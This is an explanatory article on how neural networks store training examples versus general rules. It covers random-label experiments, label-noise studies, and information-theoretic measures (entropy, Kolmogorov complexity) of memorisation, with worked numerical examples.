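# Memorisation and generalisation in neural networks: telling apart the two kinds of information a trained model stores

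## What separates storing an example from learning a rule?

A neural network memorises when it stores information about particular training examples beyond what the general regularities supply, such as a phone number from one web page or the wrong label on one photograph. It generalises when it stores regularities that also hold outside the training data, such as the rules of spelling or addition, and so succeeds on new examples. A trained network keeps both kinds of information in the same long list of numbers, with nothing to mark which is which. The difference matters in disputes over privacy and copyright, which often depend on whether a model holds a particular text. It also matters when testing models, since a high exam score is weak evidence of ability if the exam's answers were in the training data.

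### Weights, training and loss

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a probability for each possible label (cat, ship, lorry). A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model with a vocabulary cut down to four words takes the opening "So long and thanks for" and gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

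Training is a search for weights that predict well, and nobody writes rules or examples into those weights by hand. A program feeds the model some text and checks what probability the model gave to the token that came next. It converts that probability into a penalty called the loss, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The program repeats these steps a very large number of times.

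The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability, and with logarithms to base 2 it is a number of bits. If the next word is "all", the loss is −log₂ 0.44, or about 1.18 bits. If it is "that", the loss is −log₂ 0.08, about 3.64 bits. To see why these are bits in the ordinary sense, imagine two people who both have the model, one of whom wants to send the other a text in as few zeros and ones as possible. They should agree on short codes for likely words and long codes for unlikely ones. A word with probability one half deserves one binary digit, a word with probability one quarter deserves two, and a word with probability p deserves −log₂ p. Fractions of a digit make sense over a long message, where a technique called arithmetic coding brings the total very close to the sum of the losses. That sum is the text's codelength. (Training programs mostly use natural logarithms, which give 0.82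 for "all". Dividing by 0.693 converts to bits.)

Suppose further training raises the probability of "all" after "thanks for" from 0.44 to 0.88. Its codelength drops from 1.18 bits to 0.18, a saving of exactly one bit, which the weights now supply. The saving could be the same whether the model stored the title of Douglas Adams's novel *So Long, and Thanks for All the Fish* or learned that "thanks for all" is a common phrase in English.

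This is why researchers use a test set, which comes from the same kind of source as the training set but is kept out of training. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in an earlier draft of their book that the two must not overlap, because a test sentence that also appears in the training data gets an artificially high probability, a fault known as data contamination. Stored copies can produce a perfect score on the training set, but not on a test set that is really new. That newness is hard to guarantee with text from the web, because so many sentences recur there.

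### A lookup table and a rule for addition

One way to add two whole numbers between 1000 and 4999 is to look up the answer in a table with a line for each of the 16 million (4,000 × 4,000) possible pairs. The answers run from 2000 to 9998, so each takes about 13 bits to store, and the full table takes about 26 megabytes. Another way is to add column by column and carry, as children learn to do at school. This requires only the hundred sums of two single digits and the instruction about carrying, and it works for numbers of any length. If a pair is missing from the table, the rule can still add it.

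In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on 40,000 of these sums, one in 400 of the possible pairs. They focused on the first digit of the answer, which the model got right almost every time on sums outside the training set. A table of the training sums would cover hardly any of those cases. A table of only the 16 combinations of leading digits would do better, but it would still be wrong about half the time, because the columns to the right produce a carry in about half of all sums. Near-perfect accuracy means that the model handles the carry, so it has something that works like a rule, whether or not it is the method taught in school.

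Many tasks require both storing examples and learning rules. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) give the example of English verbs in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*. A rule turns "jump" into "jumped", but a model has to store "went" as the past tense of "go". It also has to store facts such as the capital of France.

A single correct answer doesn't show whether a model stored the example or learned the rule. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, illustrate this with the prompt "What is 2 to the power 100?" The answer, 1267650600228229401496703205376, is a popular number, so a model could have stored its 31 digits as a string. It could also have learned to multiply and worked the answer out, and the output would be the same. Counting bits on this one example doesn't help either.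 Encoding 31 random digits would take about 103 bits, but a model with either the stored string or a reliable procedure would need close to zero. Asking for the product of two arbitrary ten-digit numbers would be a better test, since the answer is unlikely to appear on any web page. Even then, a right answer would show only that the model has a procedure for multiplying, and the model might still have recited the power of two.

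### The random-label experiment

In a well-known experiment, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested what happens when there is no rule to find. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, and replaced every training label with one picked at random. A picture of a frog might be labelled "lorry" throughout training. They kept the networks and training settings the same. They repeated the experiment with ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes.

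When labels are assigned at random, nothing about an image predicts its label, so a network can get the training labels right only by storing which image received which label. The results below come from networks trained without any of the usual methods for reducing overfitting.

| Network and data | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
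| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 76.07% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network with three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 52.39% |
| Plain network with three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | random | 100% | 10.48% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

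Networks trained on random labels could only score at chance on the test images, which is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. Surprisingly, the small Inception network scored 100% on the training images with either true or random labels, and only the test scores differed. A perfect training score is therefore no evidence that a network has learned a rule. Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting true ones, and the networks could also fit images made of random pixels. Methods for preventing overfitting did not reliably prevent networks from fitting random labels. AlexNet failed to do so under weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but Inception V3 still fitted 91.18% of ImageNet's random labels with both weight decay and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

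A label chosen at random from ten classes takes log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits to record, so 50,000 of them take about 166,000 bits, and no rule can shorten the list. The small Inception network returned every one of those labels when given the images, so its 1.65 million weights must store at least 166,000 bits, or roughly a tenth of a bit per weight on average.

This was hard to reconcile with statistical learning theory, which had tied generalisation to simplicity. One standard measure, Rademacher complexity, is how closely, on average, the best model in a class can match labels set by coin flips. If it is low, the models cannot fit noise, and a good training score guarantees a fairly good test score. Zhang and colleagues concluded that for their networks it must be close to 1, the maximum, where a good training score guarantees nothing about the test score. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*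 (2026) argues that if the networks had amounted to a simple class, random labels would have led to high training error. The training error was almost zero, so the class is not simple, yet the same networks generalise well on natural data. The order in which a network learns patterns and noise may be part of the explanation.

When labels are random, there is no rule connecting them to the images, but a network can still learn from the structure of the images themselves. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks trained first on CIFAR-10 images with random labels and then on fresh images. The earlier training sometimes helped with the later task and sometimes hurt, so the networks had picked up something about images in general.

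### Label noise as a tool

Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on partly corrupted data, replacing each label with a random one with some fixed probability. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of noise, but as the noise increased, their test error rose steadily towards the level of random guessing. At intermediate levels, the same network classified new images better than chance and also reproduced thousands of arbitrary labels from its training set.

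They used random labels mainly to test how much a network could fit. Later researchers used label noise to distinguish memorisation from rule learning. On ordinary data, a right answer may come from either. But if an experimenter replaces the labels of known examples with wrong ones, a network applying the rule will give the correct label, so a network that returns the wrong label it was trained on has memorised it. The experimenter can then measure both the share of these wrong labels the network returns and its accuracy on clean test data.

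Du and colleagues did this with their addition model. They gave 5% of the training sums a wrong answer that differed from the correct one in every digit, so the model could not get any digit of the stored answer by adding correctly. For example, 3012 + 2473 is 5485, but the training data gave 7143. By the end of training, the model reproduced both the correct and the wrong training answers almost perfectly, and it was also near-perfect on new sums.

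Much heavier noise can hide a rule without destroying it. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained a network to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. When they corrupted 80% of the training labels, the network did badly on test data. Earlier mathematical work had shown that a network can do this kind of addition with wave-like patterns in its weights, so they kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron. The filtered network was almost perfectly accurate on the test data. A poor test score therefore doesn't prove that the weights contain no rule. However, their filter depends on knowing what the rule looks like inside a network, and nobody knows this for most tasks.

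Farné and colleagues treat random labels as stand-ins for facts. In their mathematical model, a fraction ε of the training labels are random and the rest follow a rule. A study of label noise would use the same training data, but here returning the random labels counts as a success, just as correctly naming the capital of France would.

It is less certain how far these results apply to ordinary data. A sum with a wrong answer contradicts the rule for addition, but a phone number doesn't contradict any rule. Language models can also store whole paragraphs, which contain far more information than a label of a few bits.

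### Three meanings of "memorisation"

Ordinary text has no corrupted labels to count, and researchers who study language models use "memorisation" to mean three different things.

One meaning of memorisation is information about a training example stored in the weights. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) loosely describes this as the model giving a training passage an unusually high probability. In terms of codelength, the model can encode the passage in fewer bits than its general knowledge of language would account for. Defining "general knowledge" precisely requires Shannon entropy or Kolmogorov complexity, two formal measures of information.

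The effect of one example on training also separates storing that example from learning a rule. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) compares models trained with a document to models trained without it. The document's counterfactual memorisation is the gap in how well the two sets of models predict it.

"Memorisation" can also mean reproducing training data in the output. One test is to give the model the start of a training passage and check whether it continues word for word. Getting training data out of a model this way is called extraction. Since extraction and counterfactual memorisation already have their own names, plain "memorisation" is best kept for information in the weights.

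A model's weights can store information that never appears in its output. In some of their experiments, Morris and colleagues could tell from the loss alone whether a passage had been in the training data, although prompting extracted none of the passages. Their test scored 0.97, where guessing gets 0.5. Cooper and colleagues found more extreme cases with books and Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta. For one book, a probability just above 10⁻²⁷ for a 50-token passage was already higher than comparable text from outside the training data would explain. That probability corresponds to a codelength of about 90 bits, or less than two bits per token, but nobody could run the model often enough to see such an unlikely passage come out.

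It is even easier to get a model to reproduce text it has not memorised. A capable model will repeat a passage in the prompt if told to. Cooper and colleagues found that OLMo 2 32B Instruct, whose training data are public, repeated passages from its training data and other passages at the same rate.

Most of the text that extraction recovers from language models has near-duplicates in the training data. This text scores low on counterfactual memorisation because a model trained without one copy is still trained on the others. In the 2021 experiments, two stock-option notices from the same template scored about 0.036, while an unusual announcement printed in capitals scored 0.65.

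Deleting a passage from the training data does not always stop a model from completing it word for word. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, collected 50-token passages that a model could complete exactly when given the first half. They deleted all of these passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them word for word. Some of these had survived in the data as near-duplicates or shorter fragments, and others followed a pattern, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen the passage. When the researchers also deleted text that only partly matched, the share fell to about 1%.

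## How do Shannon entropy and Kolmogorov complexity define the two kinds of information?

Counting the bits a model stores about a passage beyond its general knowledge of language requires a measure of information and a way to subtract the general knowledge. Claude Shannon introduced a measure in 1948 for random draws from a source with known probabilities. In 1965, Andrei Kolmogorov introduced another that applies to a single string of symbols, wherever it came from. Both measure information in bits, and researchers have used both to split what a trained model stores into memorisation and generalisation.

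### Entropy and a thousand noisy labels

Suppose a rule gives each of 1,000 pictures a label, 0 or 1. Someone then flips each label with probability 0.05, so about 50 are wrong, and a network trains on the result. The pictures are known, and only the labels are uncertain.

Shannon entropy is the average codelength of a random draw for someone who knows the probabilities and uses the best code for them. Weighting each outcome's codelength by its probability p(x) gives

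H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ 1/p(x).

No code has an average length below the Shannon entropy, and a good code comes within one bit of it, as Grünwald and Vitányi (2004) explain in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*.

Someone who knows the rule is uncertain only about which labels flipped. Reporting a flip takes log₂ 20, or 4.32, bits, and reporting an unflipped label takes 0.074 bits, so the average is 0.05 × 4.32 + 0.95 × 0.074, or 0.286 bits per label. The flips are independent, so their entropies add, and the total for 1,000 labels is about 286 bits. This total is the conditional entropy H(X | Y), the average number of bits needed to describe X to someone who already knows Y, where X is the labels and Y is the rule.

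Suppose someone knows only that the rule is one of 1,024 equally likely candidates, any two of which disagree on about half the pictures. Naming one candidate takes log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits. For this person the labels have an entropy of about 296 bits, 10 for the rule and 286 for the flips.

The mutual information between X and Y is how many fewer bits it takes, on average, to describe X when Y is known: I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y). Knowing the rule reduces the number of bits needed to describe the labels from 296 to 286, so the rule and the labels have 10 bits of mutual information. Mutual information is symmetric, so a person who sees the 1,000 labels also gains 10 bits about the rule, because they can work out which candidate produced the labels.

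### Splitting what the network stores

Let X be the training data, T the true model (here, the rule and the 5% flip rate) and M the trained network. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, imagined an observer who knows T exactly but has never seen the dataset. Whatever this observer learns about X by inspecting M can't be the rule, which the observer already knew, so it must be particular to the dataset. They used the idea to prove that some tasks are impossible to learn well without memorising irrelevant detail. Morris and colleagues turned it into a full account with three quantities:

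- Total memorisation is I(X; M) = H(X) − H(X | M).
- Unintended memorisation is H(X | T) − H(X | T, M).
- Generalisation, which they also call intended memorisation, is the total minus the unintended part.

In the labels example, a network that fits every label leaves no uncertainty about them, so it stores 296 bits of information about them in total. Knowing the rule would still leave 286 bits of uncertainty. The network removes these too, so it has memorised 286 bits. The other 10 bits are generalisation.

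| What the network stores | Total | Unintended memorisation | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule only | 10 bits | 0 bits | 10 bits |
| The rule and every flip | 296 bits | 286 bits | 10 bits |
| A lookup table of the 1,000 labels | 296 bits | 286 bits | 10 bits |

In the bottom row, a lookup table gets the same 10 bits of generalisation as a network that has learned the rule, even though the table is useless on a new picture. The figure is correct because training gives the network access to the rule only through the labels, and in that case the remainder equals I(T; M), the mutual information between the true model and the trained one. A table of 1,000 labels contains that information, since a reader could check all 1,024 candidate rules against it and pick the best match. A positive figure for generalisation therefore means that someone could recover the regularity from the weights.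 A test set is still needed to find out whether the network uses that regularity on new examples.

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, had earlier made a similar split for labels alone, which shows why training rewards memorisation. In their split, the training loss equals the noise that remains even when the true model is known, plus what the network has not learned about that model, plus a penalty for poor use of what it has learned, minus the label noise it has memorised. For example, a network that has learned the rule and always gives the rule's label a probability of 0.95 has a loss of about 286 bits over the training set. It has nothing more to learn about the rule, so it can lower its loss only by memorising flipped labels, and memorising all of them brings the loss to zero.

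Achille and Soatto also point out that the information needed to learn the true model has a fixed upper limit, while the information needed to fit noise grows in proportion to the training set. With 2,000 labels instead of 1,000, the rule would still take 10 bits, and the flips would take 573 bits.

A network must memorise some label noise even to fit only some of the flips. *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights* (Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues, 2020) proved a lower bound on the training errors of any network that stores a given amount of label noise. In the labels example, a network that stores none must get at least 5% of the training labels wrong on average. Reducing that to 1% requires memorising at least 206 bits of label noise.

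### One dataset and one finished model

All these quantities are averages over the rules, flips and training runs that might have occurred. Someone studying a real language model has one training set and one file of weights. Entropy doesn't apply to either alone, because a fixed string has only one possible value and therefore zero entropy. To get any other figure, one has to choose a set of strings that it might have been and assign each a probability.

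Entropy depends on which messages are possible. Grünwald and Vitányi point out that a source with only two possible messages has an entropy of at most 1 bit, however complicated the messages are, even if each is a long novel. They quote Kolmogorov, who thought that probabilities suited a stream of congratulatory telegrams but could not see how to apply them to the information in a novel, or in its translation relative to the original.

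For a neural network, the alternatives are also impractical to obtain, because nobody can retrain a large model enough times to cover them. Achille and Soatto note that computing the mutual information between weights and dataset requires the distribution of the weights over all possible datasets and training runs.

Mutual information is an average over all signals, so it can be positive even when one particular signal makes the receiver less certain. Suppose one signal means that X is certainly 1, and another, very rare signal leaves X equally likely to be 0 or 1. Before any signal arrives, X is almost certainly 1, so a person who receives the rare signal becomes less certain.

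### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. The first million binary digits of π look random, but they also have low complexity because a short program can compute them from a formula. No string has a complexity much greater than its length, because a program can contain the string and print it. Most strings have a complexity close to their length, because there are far fewer short programs than strings.

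The conditional form, K(x | y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it receives y as input. With it, Morris and colleagues restate the split for one dataset x, one true or reference model θ and one trained model θ̂:

- Total memorisation: mem(x, θ̂) = K(x) − K(x | θ̂).
- Unintended memorisation: mem_U(x, θ, θ̂) = K(x | θ) − K(x | θ, θ̂).
- Generalisation: mem_I(x, θ, θ̂) = mem(x, θ̂) − mem_U(x, θ, θ̂).

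The third line of the paper's printed definition mistakenly has mem_U, the symbol for unintended memorisation, on the left instead of mem_I. The form above matches the paper's entropy version.

Suppose exactly 50 of the 1,000 labels flipped. A program that receives the rule as input can print the labels if it also contains a list of the flipped positions. Writing out 50 positions at about 10 bits each would take 498 bits, but that wastes space because the order of the list doesn't matter. There are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose 50 labels out of 1,000, and a number that picks out one of them takes about 282 bits. The program also needs a few instructions for decoding that number. If the program receives a network that fits every label, it needs no list, because it can run the network on the pictures. So the network has memorised about 282 bits.

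The entropy calculation gave 286 bits. The 4-bit difference is the information needed to report that there were exactly 50 flips, which has a probability of about 0.058.

The two measures can differ by much more than that. Suppose the 50 flips fall on every twentieth label. Under the 5% flip rate, this arrangement is as probable as any other with 50 flips, so its codelength is still 286 bits. Its Kolmogorov complexity is far lower, because a short loop generates it. Such regular arrangements are rare, since fewer than about one in a million of the possible sets of 50 flips has a description even 20 bits shorter than 282 bits.

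### Why nobody can compute it

No program can take an arbitrary string and return its Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose one existed and was 10,000 bits long. A slightly longer program, of perhaps 11,000 bits, could then go through all strings in order, use the first program to compute the complexity of each, and print the first string with a complexity above a million bits. But no program shorter than a million bits can print that string, which is a contradiction.

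The length of any program that prints the string is an upper limit on the string's Kolmogorov complexity. So is the combined length of a compressed file and the program that unpacks it. But one can't, in general, rule out a shorter program, because some candidates keep running and no general method can tell which of them will eventually stop (the halting problem).

Upper limits on complexity are less helpful for measuring unintended memorisation, because it is the difference between two complexities. The estimate of memorisation is too high if a compression method overestimates K(x | θ) by more than K(x | θ, θ̂), and too low if it overestimates K(x | θ) by less. Morris and colleagues estimate both terms from the probabilities that the models assign to the text, so their figures for real text have this uncertainty.

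Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the choice of programming language. Grünwald and Vitányi illustrate this with LISP and Java. Adding a translator written in LISP turns any Java program into a LISP program, and the reverse works too. So for every string, the lengths of the shortest LISP and Java programs differ by at most a constant, which depends on the translators and not on the string. The constant hardly matters for a string of a billion bits, but it matters a great deal for the 282 bits of flipped labels, since a real translator would be much longer than that. Subtracting one complexity from another may not cancel the constants. An absolute number of bits for one short passage therefore has little meaning without a fixed language.

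### Agreement on average

Averaged over many draws, the two measures are close. Grünwald and Vitányi prove that if strings come from a distribution f that a computer can calculate, their average Kolmogorov complexity is at least the entropy. It exceeds the entropy by at most K(f) plus a constant, where K(f) is the length of the shortest program that calculates the probabilities. For independent flips at a rate of 5%, that program is short, so the average complexity is close to 286 bits.

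The K(f) term is necessary. A distribution that gives all its probability to one long, patternless string has zero entropy, but the string's complexity is large. The theorem still holds because any program that calculates this distribution must contain the string, so K(f) is also large.

A similar theorem holds for mutual information. Morris and colleagues use it to show that the single-string version of unintended memorisation, averaged over datasets and training runs, lies within a constant of the entropy version. In their proof, the constant is twice the complexity of the joint distribution of a training example and the trained model. A program that calculates this distribution would have to include the training procedure and, for text, the true model of the language. It could easily be longer than the few hundred bits in a short passage, which would make the guarantee very loose for single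 passages. Grünwald and Vitányi remedy this by giving every program the distribution as an input that doesn't count towards its length. This removes the K(f) term and leaves only a fixed constant.

### Adding up the examples

Researchers often want to add up the bits memorised about each example and get a figure for the whole dataset. Morris and colleagues prove a proposition that allows this, with some slack. For examples X₁ to Xₙ,

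sum of unintended memorisation of each Xᵢ ≤ unintended memorisation of the whole dataset ≤ H(M).

H(M), the entropy of the trained model, can't exceed the number of bits used to store its weights. A network with ten 16-bit weights holds at most 160 bits, so it couldn't memorise all 286 bits of flips, however long it trained.

The left-hand inequality means that adding up what a network has memorised about each example gives a lower limit on what it has memorised about the dataset. The two amounts can be equal, as in the labels example, where a network that fits everything has memorised 0.286 bits about each label and 286 bits about the set. The sum can also be smaller. If a network stored only whether two fair coin tosses came out the same, it would hold one bit about the pair but nothing about either toss alone, so the sum over examples would be zero.

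The proof requires the examples to be independent once the true model is known. The noisy labels meet this condition because each flip is independent of the others for someone who knows the rule. The labels are dependent only when the rule is unknown, since each label is then a clue to the rule and so to the other labels.

Duplicates violate the condition. Suppose the 1,000 pictures were 500 pictures, each included twice with the same label and the same flip. There would be only 143 bits of noise to memorise, but the sum over all 1,000 examples would still be 286. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, a 2023 paper, assumes independent documents in its proofs but acknowledges that real training data contain duplicates and that real text changes over time. Morris and colleagues removed repeated 64-token sequences from their text before training. This deals with exact copies, but two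 news stories based on the same press release remain dependent even given perfect knowledge of English.

### Text has no agreed true model

In the labels example, we know the true model because someone wrote the rule and chose the flip rate. For natural text the true distribution is unknown, and Grünwald and Vitányi warn that the distribution behind a set of data may not exist at all. Artificial text can be generated from a known distribution. *Transparency at the Source* (2023) describes a very large probabilistic grammar, derived from a collection of parsed sentences, that generates a training corpus with exactly known probabilities.

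If the true model omits a regularity, a network that learns it will appear to have memorised data. Suppose an analyst's version of the rule covers only 900 of the 1,000 pictures and treats the other 100 labels as coin tosses. The labels then take about 358 bits to describe instead of 286. A network that has learned the whole rule and none of the flips shortens that description by about 71 bits. The formula counts this saving as unintended memorisation, although the network has memorised nothing.

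Measurements of English suggest that this is a practical problem. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) used four language models to measure the codelength of the next character as they increased the amount of preceding text. Shannon had thought that the gain from extra context levelled off at around 100 characters, but in the general web text they tested, codelengths were still falling at about 10,000. Poems needed more bits per character than web pages or Wikipedia, and their codelengths did seem to level off.

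These codelengths are only upper limits on the true entropy. Three of the four models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters, but that doesn't show they are close to the true entropy, because models with similar designs and training data could miss the same patterns. Scheibner and colleagues can't say whether the differences between genres come from the texts or from the models' training data. And since more context keeps lowering the codelength, the number of bits left in a passage after subtracting "general knowledge of English" depends on how much of the surrounding document the true model is given.

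It is also unclear what the true model should include. The capital of France is a regularity of web text, where thousands of pages mention it, but not of English grammar. A model that stores "Paris" has generalised if the true model covers web text, but memorised if it covers only grammar. Morris and colleagues replace the true model with a reference model, which for real text is a large model trained on much more data. This makes the calculation possible, and whether a stored fact counts as generalisation or memorisation then depends on what the larger model has learned.

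The figure for generalisation also depends on the list of rules that might have been true. With 1,024 candidates, learning the rule counts as 10 bits. With about a million, it would count as 20 bits for the same network. The 286 bits of memorised flips would stay the same, because that calculation assumes the rule is already known. Brown and colleagues also need such a list, in the form of a distribution over possible problems, because a learner that knew the exact problem in advance could ignore the data and output the best answer. For real text, unintended memorisation is better defined than generalisation, because nobody has a list of the languages that English might have been.

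Both measures also assume an observer with unlimited computing power. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that randomness depends on the observer. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that expands a small secret number, the seed, into a long string that no feasible computation can distinguish from random bits. Suppose such a generator chose which 5% of a million labels to flip. The Kolmogorov complexity of the flips would be a few thousand bits at most, enough for the generator and its seed. A network has no feasible way to find the seed, so to fit every label it would have to store the flips as if they were random, which takes about 286,000 bits.

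## How are the bits memorised about one example counted?

The Kolmogorov version of unintended memorisation applies to one passage and one finished model, but no program can compute it. Morris and colleagues estimate it by replacing each shortest program with a code from a language model. They need only the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to each token of the passage.

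### From probabilities to codelengths

Arithmetic coding turns those probabilities into a message. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into segments, one for each token in the vocabulary, with widths equal to the model's probabilities. The sender keeps the segment for the actual first token, divides it in the same way for the second token, and so on to the end of the passage. If the first two tokens have probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4, the remaining segment is 1/8 wide, and it takes about three binary digits to identify it. A receiver with the same model can draw the same segments and recover the tokens.

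The width of the final segment is the product of all the probabilities, so the message is at most two digits longer than the sum of the losses. Researchers need only that sum and never produce the message.

Let L_ref be the passage's codelength under the reference model and L_model its codelength under the trained model. Morris and colleagues make these replacements:

- K(x | θ), where the program receives the reference model, becomes L_ref.
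- K(x | θ̂), where it receives the trained model, becomes L_model.
- K(x | θ, θ̂), where it receives both, becomes the smaller of L_ref and L_model.

The last replacement makes sense because someone with both models can use whichever gives the shorter message. Strictly, the receiver would need one more bit to know which model the sender used, but the estimate leaves that bit out.

Unintended memorisation is then L_ref minus the smaller of the two codelengths. This equals the difference between the codelengths if the trained model gives the shorter one, and zero otherwise.

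### A passage of 64 tokens

With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, a uniform code, which treats every token as equally likely, uses log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits per token, or 704 bits for a passage of 64 tokens. If the reference model encodes the passage in 200 bits and the trained model encodes it in 150, the trained model has memorised 50 bits about the passage. Its encoding is 554 bits shorter than the uniform code's, and the other 504 bits come from regularities that the reference model also captures.

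If the trained model needs 230 bits instead, the reference has the shorter code and the count of memorised bits is zero.

| Trained model's codelength | Total saving against the uniform code | Unintended memorisation | Shared regularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 bits | 554 bits | 50 bits | 504 bits |
| 230 bits | 474 bits | 0 bits | 474 bits |

In both rows, the shared regularity is 704 minus the longer of the two codelengths, which is the saving that both models achieve.

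The choice of the uniform code affects the 504 bits but not the 50 bits, which come from comparing two models. The 504-bit figure uses 704 bits as a stand-in for K(x), which is a high estimate because some English words are far more common than others. A code based only on how often each token occurs might need 560 bits, and the shared regularity would then be 360 bits, even with the same models. If a file compressor needed 450 bits, the shared regularity would be 250 bits.

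Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, write the uniform baseline into their definition of total memorisation. For n examples with inputs xᵢ and labels yᵢ from a vocabulary of V tokens, it is

M = Σ (log₂ V + log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)).

A model that guesses uniformly scores zero, and one that is certain of every correct label scores n log₂ V, where n is the number of training examples and V is the vocabulary size. In one task, a small model learns to divide numbers modulo 113, so every answer is a whole number from 0 to 112. The training set contains half of the possible problems, 6,328 of them. The vocabulary has 115 tokens, the 113 numbers plus the division and equals signs, so the maximum score is about 43,300 bits. A model that had learned only that the signs are never answers, and guessed uniformly among the numbers, would score about 160 bits. A model that is certain of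 every correct training answer scores the full 43,300, whether it has learned to divide or has stored a table of answers. So a total measured against a uniform code can't separate memorisation from generalisation unless the labels are random and there is no rule to learn.

### Rise and fall on web text

Morris and colleagues applied the method to FineWeb, a public collection of web text for training language models. They trained transformers, the usual design for language models, of different sizes on different amounts of this text, cut into 64-token passages. Across all the paper's experiments, the models had between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters. FineWeb's documents were already deduplicated, but cutting them to 64 tokens created new duplicates, so before training they removed the repeated sequences, which made up 1–2% of the passages.

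They used two kinds of reference model. One had the same number of parameters as the trained model but was trained on the entire dataset. The other, which they call an oracle, was whichever model had the lowest loss on the evaluation text, and it could be much larger than the trained model.

Larger models memorised more bits per passage, and models trained on larger training sets memorised fewer. The total memorised over the training set, measured against the oracle, first rose and then fell as the training set grew.

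To see why, suppose a model has room for a million bits and the reference needs 200 bits for each passage. With 1,000 passages, the model can store every one and save 200,000 bits. With 5,000, the saving reaches a million bits and the model is full. Beyond that point, storing shared patterns reduces the loss more than storing passages does. A pattern that takes 10,000 bits to store and saves one bit per passage isn't worth storing for 5,000 passages, but for 50,000 it saves five times as many bits as it takes to store. The more room such patterns take up, the less is left for individual passages. Random strings share no patterns, so the total memorised about them levels off instead of falling.

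Morris and colleagues also mention another reason for the fall on web text. As the training set grows, the small model does worse on average than the larger oracle, and the count is zero for every passage on which it does worse. Some of the decline therefore reflects the oracle's size, so the steepness of the decline doesn't show how much stored detail the trained model has lost. The same-size reference has a similar problem. When the training set grows to the entire dataset, the trained model and the reference have learned from the same text, so the count must be close to zero whatever they have stored.

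Passages with rare words had the highest counts. Seventeen of the twenty most memorised passages contained text in another language, such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. This is partly because a count can never exceed the reference model's codelength. If the reference model needs 600 bits to encode a line of Japanese and 20 to encode a stock phrase, the trained model can save at most 600 bits on the first and 20 on the second. A reference model with little Japanese in its training data may also assign low probability to ordinary Japanese grammar, so a trained model that had learned some of that grammar would then seem to have memorised the passage.

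Morris and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to other data, model designs or training methods. They published a later version in 2026 as *How much can language models memorize?*. Its abstract still separates unintended memorisation from generalisation, and still describes memorised bits falling once a model is full. The 2025 abstract described that turning point as the start of grokking, in which a model begins to succeed on unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples, but the 2026 abstract does not use the word. The paper received an honourable mention at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), as Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*. The award comment praises the division as "a novel perspective" and describes the capacity estimate, about 3.6 bits per parameter, as a bold claim.

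### The choice of reference model

In the table below, the trained model always needs 150 bits for the 64-token passage, and only the reference changes.

| Reference model | Its codelength | Unintended memorisation | Shared regularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model that never saw the passage | 260 bits | 110 bits | 444 bits |
| Same-size model that never saw the passage | 200 bits | 50 bits | 504 bits |
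| Larger model that never saw the passage | 170 bits | 20 bits | 534 bits |
| Larger model that trained on the passage | 120 bits | 0 bits | 554 bits |

The count wrongly includes ordinary regularities if the reference model is weak, and it misses the trained model's memorisation if the reference has memorised the passage too. The second error is hard to rule out for web text, because a large reference model has probably trained on much of the same web.

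Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, tested how much this matters by giving the reference model more and more exposure to the sequences they were evaluating. They score each token by the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's, which is the gap between the two codelengths at that token. The signal almost vanished as exposure increased. High-scoring positions were at first about 37 times as likely as others to belong to a word-for-word reproduction, but by the end only 1.4 times. The measure of how well the method told whole sequences apart fell from 0.92 to 0.49, where guessing gets 0.5.

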